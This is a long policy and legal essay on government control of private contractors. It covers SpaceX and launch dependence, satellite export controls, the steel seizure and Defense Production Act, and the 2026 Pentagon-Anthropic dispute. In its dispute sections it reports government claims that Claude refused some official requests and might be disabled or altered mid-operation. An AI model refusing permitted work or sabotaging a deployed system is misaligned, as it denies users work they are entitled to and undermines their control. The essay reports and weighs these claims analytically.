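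NASA had been the main civilian launch customer for the private manufacturers of the Delta and Atlas rockets. It was now phasing out those rockets and selling launches on its own Space Shuttle for less than the manufacturers charged, so their launch businesses could hardly survive.

On January 28, 1986, the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The rest of the fleet did not fly again until September 1988. Within months of the accident, the launch shortage was so severe that American companies were turning even to China, according to *Private Launchers Can Ease America's Space Vehicle Crisis* (Copulos, 1986). In August 1986, President Reagan ordered a replacement orbiter and restricted the Shuttle to government payloads. NASA abandoned its plan to make the Shuttle pay its way with commercial cargo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Orders Shuttle,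 Limits NASA Mission*. Reagan predicted that private companies would launch commercial satellites better and more cheaply.

The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that a federal official expected demand for at least 10 to 15 private launches a year from 1989, but that Ariane, the only commercial alternative, could manage eight and had no spare capacity. American companies did not begin launching commercial satellites until 1989, using rockets whose production lines Air Force orders had helped to revive. By then Ariane had a full order book, and it went on to launch more than half the world's commercial satellites through much of the 1990s.

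European governments paid to develop Ariane, and the French space agency was the largest shareholder in Arianespace, the company that sold its launches, so Ariane's success was not a victory of private enterprise over the state. The rocket also failed in May 1986 and did not fly for more than a year, but customers had few other launchers to choose from. The United States erred by making one vehicle the only way into space and pricing its launches so low that nobody could afford to build an alternative.

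### Satellites as munitions

American companies still led the world in making satellites. In the 1990s they often launched their satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. When some rockets failed, engineers from the manufacturers Hughes and Loral helped find out why. US investigators concluded that the engineers had given China knowledge useful for missiles, and the companies later paid tens of millions of dollars in penalties.

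Congress responded by returning commercial communications satellites to the Munitions List, the State Department's register of weapons, from March 15, 1999, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). The less restrictive Commerce Department had controlled their export since 1996. After the change, manufacturers needed the same kind of licence as for tanks and missiles, even to sell to allies.

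The industry soon reported a sharp loss of business. American manufacturers won 75 percent of the world's orders for large commercial communications satellites between 1995 and 1999, but only 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000, according to Mowry (2000), in *Common Ground*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated that the American share fell from about 70 percent to under 30 percent by 2008. According to Breaking Defense, the Aerospace Industries Association calculated that manufacturers lost $21 billion of revenue between 1999 and 2009.

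The Space Review's estimate was much smaller, $1.5 billion to $3 billion, and counted only Chinese orders that had gone to foreign suppliers since 1999. That is too narrow, because the rules also deterred customers elsewhere. The satellite operator Arabsat, for example, left Lockheed Martin for a European manufacturer in 2003, mainly for fear of American export rules. But the industry's figure probably overstates the rules' effect. Seven months is a short period in a business with a few dozen orders a year, the market was shrinking, and a weak euro made European satellites cheap in 2000. The State Department also said that licensing had become much faster by the end of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). American companies clearly lost business because of the controls, but nobody has established how much.

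The government took more than a decade to relax its export controls on satellites. In April 2012 the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) advised Congress that most communications satellites could leave the Munitions List without harming national security (Law360, 2012). Congress then let the president move them, and in 2014 they returned to the Commerce Department's list, although the ban on exports to China remained. By then European manufacturers had sold satellites marketed as containing no American parts. Shareholders in the American firms received no compensation for the lost customers, because the government had not taken the firms themselves.

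### How contracting produced SpaceX

By 2006 the Pentagon was close to having a single launch supplier again. Boeing and Lockheed Martin had both built large rockets for it but found too few commercial customers. That year, with the government's approval, they merged their launch businesses into United Launch Alliance (ULA).

NASA tried a different kind of contract in the same year. It promised companies fixed payments for reaching set milestones in developing a cargo service for the International Space Station, instead of covering their costs and adding a fee as it usually did. The companies had to find the rest of the money. SpaceX, which Elon Musk had founded in 2002, was one of the winners and developed the Falcon 9 rocket for about $300 million. NASA later estimated that its traditional approach would have cost about $4 billion.

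In 2014, NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to fly astronauts. Boeing received the larger contract, but its capsule developed faults on its first crewed flight, in 2024, and returned without its two astronauts, who came home in a SpaceX capsule. This is the strongest case for contracting in American space history, because a government that had chosen one builder in advance would very likely have chosen Boeing.

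SpaceX then outcompeted the other firms. In 2025 it flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main military launch programme and all five American missions to the space station, according to *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (Washington Technology, 2026). *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms* (Novelly, 2026) puts the company's share of all American orbital launches that year at nearly 94 percent. That share includes launches of SpaceX's own Starlink internet satellites, so the military figure better measures the government's dependence on the company.

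SpaceX depends much less on the government than older contractors do, partly because it has access to private money. Federal agencies supplied 25.2 percent of its revenue in 2023 and 20.9 percent, or about $3.9 billion, in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX's Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). In June 2026 SpaceX offered shares to the public at an expected price that would raise about $75 billion. Musk was to keep roughly 82 percent of the votes, which would give him control of the government's main launch company.

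### The quarrel of June 2025

On June 5, 2025, after Musk had attacked President Trump's tax and spending bill, Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin "decommissioning" Dragon, the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts. Without it, NASA would have had to rely on Russia to reach the space station (Associated Press, *Musk's threat to decommission Dragon space capsule would leave NASA dependent*, 2025). Within hours, a stranger on X advised both men to cool off, and Musk agreed and withdrew the threat (SpacePolicyOnline, *Musk Threatens to Decommission Dragon Amid Feud with Trump*, 2025).

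Trump's threat to cancel SpaceX's contracts lasted longer. The White House told the Defense Department and NASA to collect details of the contracts, worth roughly $22 billion, according to Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*. According to MEAWW's *Trump's effort to cancel Elon Musk's contracts fails* (2025), the Wall Street Journal later reported that the review had mainly confirmed how vital the company was. SpaceX has since won at least $10 billion in new government contracts, Novelly writes, citing a left-leaning campaign group.

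Trump and Musk each had real power over the other but could not use much of it without hurting themselves. The government can end contracts whenever it likes, and SpaceX needs federal licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies. But cancelling SpaceX's contracts would have left American astronauts without their only domestic ride to orbit and most military satellites without a launcher. Musk could have withdrawn the Dragon spacecraft, but that would have broken a contract and invited the government to use its emergency powers. When Roosevelt cancelled the airmail contracts in 1934, he could at least hand the mail to the Army, whereas Trump had no equivalent substitute for SpaceX.

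### A supplier that can refuse

The balance has since moved further towards SpaceX. In its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company warned that it might put its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts, partly because of the costs of federal rules and partly because it wants to launch data centres into orbit. It is also retiring Falcon 9 in favour of Starship, a much larger rocket that many military satellites do not fit. By autumn 2026, SpaceX had declined a Space Force request to book launches for three future missions, and no other company had offered to take them, according to a Politico report relayed by Boggioni (2026) in *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program*.

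The alternatives to SpaceX were unreliable. Booster problems had grounded ULA's Vulcan, and in May a New Glenn rocket from Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin had exploded on the company's only Florida launchpad. SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026) reported in October that the Space Force had moved six launches from Vulcan to SpaceX. This made the Space Force more dependent on SpaceX even as SpaceX was turning it down.

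When Democrats promised to investigate SpaceX's contracts after winning Congress in November, Musk wrote that he was "happy to cancel any that the government doesn't want". He also said that government work would fall below 10 percent of revenue that quarter, according to WBAP's *'Just Say The Word'* (2026). The Defense Production Act would let the president move a military satellite ahead of SpaceX's other launches. It would be far less useful for keeping an unprofitable rocket in production, because a company can generally refuse a priority order for something it no longer supplies.

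The Pentagon is again funding competitors to SpaceX. In November it backed two smaller rocket companies, Stoke Space and Rocket Lab, with loans of $150 million each for factories and launch sites, though Rocket Lab's loan is still conditional (Werner, 2026, *SpaceX's Rivals Are Already Filling The Void Left By Falcon 9*). Novelly expects it will take years before any competitor can replace SpaceX on critical missions.

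## The 1952 steel seizure and the legal limits on taking over an American company

The Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to fill its orders first, but it does not let a president run the company. In April 1952 President Truman took over most of the American steel industry on his own authority, and the Supreme Court stopped him within eight weeks.

### Truman and the steel mills

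The United States was fighting in Korea, and the government was controlling wages and prices. In March 1952 a federal board recommended a raise for steelworkers. The companies would not pay it unless they could charge about $12 more for a ton of steel, which officials refused to allow, so the union called a strike for April 9. A few hours before the deadline, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills.

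Little changed inside the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them on behalf of the government. Truman told Congress the next morning that it could overrule him, but it took no action. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, he could have asked a court to suspend the strike for 80 days, but he had vetoed that law, and the union had already postponed the strike for longer than that.

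In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for a six-justice majority of the Supreme Court that a president's power to seize property must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that Truman's seizure had no basis in either. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, did allow seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions and complained that the procedure was too slow. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies to settle labour disputes but decided against it. Black also rejected the argument that Truman could seize the steel mills as commander in chief.

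The government argued that the companies could sue for money later. Black answered that earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for property that officials took unlawfully. An owner facing an unauthorised seizure therefore has good reason to ask a court to stop it at once.

Sawyer returned the mills the same day, and the workers went on strike for 53 days. The Army had to close its largest shell factory for lack of steel. The damage was serious, but much less than the "national catastrophe" the government had predicted. The strike ended when the government let the companies raise prices by about $5 a ton.

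### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now rely more on Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on Black's opinion. As President Roosevelt's attorney general, Jackson had defended the seizure of a strike-bound aircraft factory in California in June 1941. Truman's lawyers quoted that defense back to him. Jackson replied that the aircraft company had been under contract to the government and had not objected. He also admitted that advising a president had probably shaped his views more than the usual legal materials.

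Jackson sorted presidential acts by what Congress had said about them. A president who acts with the authority of Congress, express or implied, is at his strongest, and an owner can win only by showing that the whole federal government lacks the power. If Congress has said nothing, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. A president who defies the express or implied will of Congress is at his weakest. He can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group.

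The ruling was narrower than the vote suggests. According to Fisher's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, only Black and William Douglas insisted that a president needs specific authority to seize private property. The three dissenters thought the emergency justified Truman's seizure. In 1981 the Supreme Court used Jackson's categories to uphold an agreement that suspended Americans' legal claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long tolerated similar agreements. Silence from Congress can therefore help a president, at least when presidents have often done the same thing before.

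### The telephone takeover of 1918

Congress gave President Wilson the authority that Truman lacked. In July 1918, with telegraph workers threatening to strike, it passed a resolution that let him take over the telephone, telegraph, cable and radio systems until the end of the war, for just compensation. The Post Office took charge of the telephones and telegraphs on August 1. Its head, Albert Burleson, had long wanted public ownership of both.

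The managers stayed in their jobs, as the steel mills' managers later would. Under a contract signed that October, the government agreed to maintain the property of AT&T, the dominant telephone company, and to cover its interest payments and its usual dividend of $8 a share. The government also continued the fee of 4.5 percent of revenue that AT&T had been collecting from its local companies.

Burleson needed more revenue to pay for all this. New customers had to pay a connection charge from September, and in January 1919 long-distance rates rose by about a fifth. State regulators sued because setting local rates had been their job. The Supreme Court ruled against them that June, holding that Congress had given the federal government complete control. Revenue still fell short, and the Treasury paid about $13 million to cover the deficit.

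The government kept the lines after the fighting ended in November 1918, and at about the time of the armistice it also took over the undersea cables. A cable company sued, but Judge Learned Hand refused to second-guess the president's view that the country still needed the cables. In July 1919 Congress voted to return everything at the end of the month. It kept the higher telephone rates in force for up to four more months, which gave the companies time to ask the states to make them permanent.

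AT&T's owners profited from the takeover at its customers' expense, though one year of wartime inflation is too little evidence to judge public management. Unlike in 1952, Congress had authorized the takeover beforehand, so no one could get a court to undo it, even after the fighting had stopped.

### What remains of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 included a power to requisition property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let this power expire in 1953, along with the powers to control wages and prices and settle labour disputes. The government mostly retains the power to make companies fill its orders first, under Title I, and to expand production through loans, purchases and subsidies, under Title III. In *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, Schadlow recalls that Senator Phil Gramm called the act powerful and potentially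 dangerous. Gramm was probably referring to Title I.

Title I gives the government two powers. With a priority order, it can make a company accept a contract and fill it before other work. With an allocation order, it can decide who gets "materials, services, and facilities", and on what conditions. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 priority orders a year, but allocation orders are rare. A company that wilfully disobeys an order risks a $10,000 fine, and its managers could spend a year in prison. Companies that comply are protected from lawsuits over the resulting delays to other customers' orders.

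The wording of Title I of the Defense Production Act limits how the president can use it. It excludes contracts of employment, so the president cannot use it to force anyone to take or keep a job. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the need cannot be met otherwise without serious disruption. "National defence" is a broad term, however. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule issued in December, sets out how that department will use the same powers over energy.

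The act gives the government its main power to direct private industry, but most of its provisions are temporary, and Congress has recently been renewing them a few months at a time. They lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived them six weeks later. During the gap, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not place new priority contracts, although work under existing ones could continue. Congress then extended the provisions to January 30, 2026, then to September 30, and, in a stopgap budget law that September, to December 11. As of December 5, that was still the expiry date.

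A bill to renew the Defense Production Act for five years would also narrow it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that a president could use Title I only after declaring a national emergency or natural disaster, or after the health secretary had found a public health emergency. Controls on civilian distribution would last a year, with one possible extension of 180 days. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The emergency requirement might not restrain a president much. Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office, and the Interior Department cites that emergency in explaining its new rule.

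### Seizure laws still on the books

Presidents could still lawfully seize a company after the requisition power ended in 1953. The other statute that Black named, the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president order goods for the armed forces and, if a company refuses to supply them, take over its plant in return for just compensation. The Communications Act of 1934 contains a permanent version of the 1918 resolution, which lets the president take control of wire communications during a war or the threat of one.

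Neither law fits AI well. The first covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces, and a court would have to decide whether a model's weights, which are a file of numbers, qualify. The second concerns communications, and although a data centre is connected to communication networks, its main business is computing. No president has tried to use either law on an AI company.

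### Patents and secret inventions

The government can use any American patent without asking. The owner cannot get a court order to stop the government, or a contractor working with its consent, and can only sue for reasonable compensation. The threat alone can get the government a much lower price. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary talked of buying generic copies of the antibiotic Cipro, and its maker, Bayer, cut the government's price from $1.77 a pill to 95 cents.

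Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can also order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national security. Each order lasts a year, but the office can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can claim compensation for damage the order causes. Several thousand of these orders are in force.

Both powers apply only to inventions that someone has tried to patent. A frontier AI company protects its model weights by keeping them secret, and it never has to describe them to the patent office. AI also has no equivalent of the rule that makes nuclear weapons information classified as soon as it is created.

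### What the owners would be paid

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation but lets the government pay after it takes the property, so owners usually cannot block a lawful taking by disputing the amount. Compensation is normally the property's fair market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts base it on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so an AI model's military value to the Pentagon would not by itself raise the amount owed.

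When the government takes over a working business, the owners can lose customers as well as the use of their buildings and machines. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court held in 1949 that the government owed the owners some compensation for lost customers in addition to rent. The owners of an AI company would have a much larger but much less certain claim of this kind.

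Suppose investors see a one-in-five chance that a company will be worth $3 trillion in ten years, and otherwise expect it to be worth nothing. If they want a return of 10 percent a year, the company is worth about $231 billion today. If they want 20 percent, it is worth $97 billion. If the chance of success is three in ten and they want 10 percent, it is worth $347 billion. Each set of assumptions is defensible, and a court would have to choose among them. The price in the latest funding round would help. But the newest investors often hold shares with special rights, such as getting their money back first, so multiplying their price by the total number of shares can overstate what the company is worth.

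Staff are also a difficulty because the company does not own its researchers, and many could leave within weeks. Courts value property on the day of the taking, so the government would bear the loss if researchers resigned afterwards. If they resigned during months of public threats of a takeover, the company would already be worth less when the government took it. American courts are supposed to disregard a fall in value caused by the planned taking, a problem Britain tried to solve in 1977 by using old share prices. But they do count the effect of ordinary regulation. An AI company's value might fall because investors fear seizure, because they expect strict safety rules, or because a competitor has released a better model, and no appraiser could separate these causes with much confidence.

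### An order to hand over model weights

Suppose the president orders a company to give the Pentagon a copy of its best AI model's weights. The law is much clearer on some related demands than on this one.

| Demand | Most likely legal basis | How settled |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the Pentagon before other customers | Priority order | Mostly settled, for services the company already sells |
| Use a patented training method | Patent law | Settled; the owner can only sue for payment |
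| Deliver a copy of the weights | Priority or allocation order | Open |
| Let officials run the company | Selective Service Act, or a new law | Open under the old law; strong under a new one |
| Retrain the model | Priority order | Open |

If Congress passed a law requiring the company to give the Pentagon a copy of its model, the company would be left arguing mainly about compensation. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the company would probably have a claim even though it kept its own copy. Its loss might be little more than a licence fee if the Pentagon's copy stayed in a secure military building, but a leak could destroy most of the model's commercial value.

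Without a new law, the government would probably turn to Title I of the Defense Production Act. It could argue that model weights are "materials", which the act defines to include products and some technical information. The company would have a good defense in the Commerce Department's rules, which let a supplier reject a priority order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. The weights of most frontier models fit that description, since customers pay to use the model and never receive the file. But the department could rewrite this regulation.

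The company could also argue that being forced to hand over permanently property it has never offered for sale amounts to requisition, a power Congress gave up in 1953. If a court agreed, the order would fall into Jackson's weakest category. The government would reply that it was offering to buy a copy, and that Congress did not forbid requisition by letting the power expire. The company's argument seems stronger, particularly since the Supreme Court has in recent years required clear authority from Congress for measures of great economic importance, but the answer will remain uncertain until a court rules on such an order.

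Timing would matter more than it did in 1952, when Sawyer could give the steel mills back. A court could order the Pentagon to delete a file, but by then Pentagon engineers might have studied it for weeks, and the company could not easily check for other copies. The company would need an emergency ruling before it delivered anything.

### Making a company change its model

It is even less certain whether the government can make a company retrain a model, for example so that it stops refusing certain military work. The question became urgent in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic. A company that already sells customised models would find it hard to claim that it does not offer this service. But a company that has never sold a model without safeguards could call this a new product, which the current rules allow it to refuse. The rules also let a supplier turn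 down a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, but it is unclear whether limits on use count as such terms.

The company might also invoke freedom of speech. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected that the government was forcing it to write code, which it considered speech, and to undermine its own product. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the objection. One weakness in the argument is that armed forces routinely order products to their own specifications, and a tank does not express its manufacturer's opinions. But a court might well treat a language model differently, because it produces text and its developer has made many choices about what it should refuse to write.

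Even a company that lost could not force its engineers to do the work, because Title I does not cover employment and they could resign. But a government that already had the model's weights could hire a contractor to retrain the model without the company's cooperation.

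## The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. It never used the Act, so no court has decided whether the government can force an AI company to change its model or its terms. The Pentagon blacklisted the company instead. One federal court has since struck down most of the blacklisting, and another has upheld the part that keeps Anthropic's model, Claude, out of military systems.

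### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might pick a target and launch a strike without a human decision.

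Neither side disputes most of what happened next, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract.

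Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company serve the military without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

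The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Hegseth made the designations formal on March 3, under two laws. The following day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, sent Amodei a message about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The two sides never reached a deal. The Pentagon told its units to remove Claude within 180 days, and by early October it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

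### The two sides' arguments

The Pentagon held that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael made the case for the designation in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation, and that AI models are too opaque for the military to be sure of finding hidden changes.

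The government cited several incidents to support its position. An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call for permission if it needed an exception to either of the two limits. Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

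Anthropic replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. It said it had never objected to particular military operations, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The company also said it could not carry out the sabotage that Michael described. Once a Claude model is running on a military system, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before installing. The disease-control agency had been using the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security work, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

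The Pentagon had a strong case for deciding how it used Anthropic's software. Armed forces cannot easily plan around a supplier that may refuse, and missile makers do not choose targets. This was a reason to buy from another supplier, as Anthropic accepted, but it was poor evidence that the company might commit sabotage. The threat to use the Defense Production Act weakens the sabotage claim further, because an official who really feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the company to keep supplying software for war. Hegseth's two threats did make sense together as bargaining, since a product can be essential and still come with unacceptable terms.

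### Why two courts disagreed

Challenges under the 2018 law that Hegseth used go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Challenges under the older law go to a district court, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao; Karen Henderson dissenting |
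| Measures under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under the older law | Exclusion from Pentagon supply chains under the 2018 law |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
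| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The Pentagon won |

The Washington judges did not have to rule on the measures that were hardest to defend, such as Hegseth's order to contractors. In San Francisco the government conceded that no statute authorised that order.

The wording of the two laws also mattered. Lin held that the older law is aimed at covert acts by hostile parties, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority applied a law that covers "any person", so it did not need to find that Anthropic was an enemy. The majority pointed to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure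 whether Claude would work when needed.

Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind. The objection has some force, because "manipulate" probably means something similar to sabotage and malicious functions in a list that begins with them, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon about its limits.

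The courts also emphasised different facts about Claude. Lin stressed that the two military limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The majority stressed what Anthropic builds into the model. Neither court was wrong, because Anthropic sets limits by contract and also trains Claude to refuse some requests. Claude might therefore refuse a request in combat that nobody had thought to test. But the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic was the difference.

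Both courts agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public statements about AI, but they disagreed about whether those statements had caused the blacklisting. The majority's reasoning, which appears at length in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relied on the sequence of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had hired it anyway. It kept negotiating after Amodei published a January essay about AI weapons, and acted only when the company refused the contract term.

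Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same events, noting that the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years without calling them a security risk, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. The timing doesn't show which conclusion is right, because that statement both refused the Pentagon's terms and criticised them.

Michael's memorandum is better evidence, but it supports both sides. According to it, the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grew again when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without the public criticism, whereas the majority required Anthropic to prove that the criticism was the cause. With evidence this mixed, which side bore the burden of proof could easily have decided the outcome.

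The courts differed on procedure too. Lin held that the Pentagon should have let Anthropic respond before it acted. The majority accepted prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards, which the 2018 law allows in urgent cases. It also left it to the president and the defence secretary to weigh military risks, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

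Henderson dissented because she concluded that the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free-speech claim. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach, while Katsas and Rao had emphasised how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The split was not purely partisan. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and President Biden appointed Lin, but the first President Bush, a Republican, appointed Henderson.

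On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not decided by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against an earlier order by Lin had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

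### What the blacklisting cost Anthropic

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, and civilian agencies acted within days of Trump's order. The Treasury and the State Department, for example, stopped using Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. One business partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, according to Lin's order.

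Anthropic told the court that the measures together would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so most of the projected loss must have been from other customers. Hegseth's order to contractors, the measure with no legal basis, would therefore probably have cost Anthropic the most.

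These figures were the company's forecast, which assumed that the measures would stay in force, but they mostly did not. Lin suspended them on March 26, less than a month after Trump's announcement, and her August ruling made the protection permanent. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic puts the business already lost in the billions, a stronger claim than the forecast in the court record. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had suspended the measures.

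The effect on Anthropic's valuation is even harder to measure because the company was not listed on a stock exchange. Investors had valued it at $380 billion in a funding round two weeks before the blacklisting. Some investors contacted the company with concerns. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The exclusion under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during the war with Iran, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The exclusion bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon but not for other customers, though keeping the two kinds of work separate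 can be awkward. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but its reading is plausible. If openly disclosed restrictions in a product can count as a security risk, many other software companies have reason to fear a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

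### Control over releases and research

Parts of the government still dealt with Anthropic during the dispute. In April the company announced that it would provide Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, for defensive work, and Amodei discussed it with White House officials. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so part of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while the rest was removing Claude.

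In June the government temporarily restricted access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. A serious gap in Fable 5's safeguards could have given anyone access to some of Mythos's capabilities, but Anthropic thought the problem was limited.

Temporary halts over suspected defects are ordinary regulation in some industries. Aviation authorities, for example, can ground an airliner because Congress gave them that power and set out how they must use it. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI models, which leaves companies less protected if officials overestimate a danger and the public less protected if they underestimate it.

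Trump's executive order of the same month did not fill this gap, because its 30-day channel for showing the government new models before release is voluntary. This is formally weaker than the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order. In practice, how free companies are to decline depends on what they expect to happen if they do, and Anthropic's experience in February may have made some of them more cautious about declining.

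In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, they said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the results and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

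The NSA has a reasonable case for caution, because a method of breaking widely used encryption could expose banks and governments before anyone could replace that encryption. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agrees that disclosure needs care but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause would mainly delay repairs if a rival's models can find the same weaknesses.

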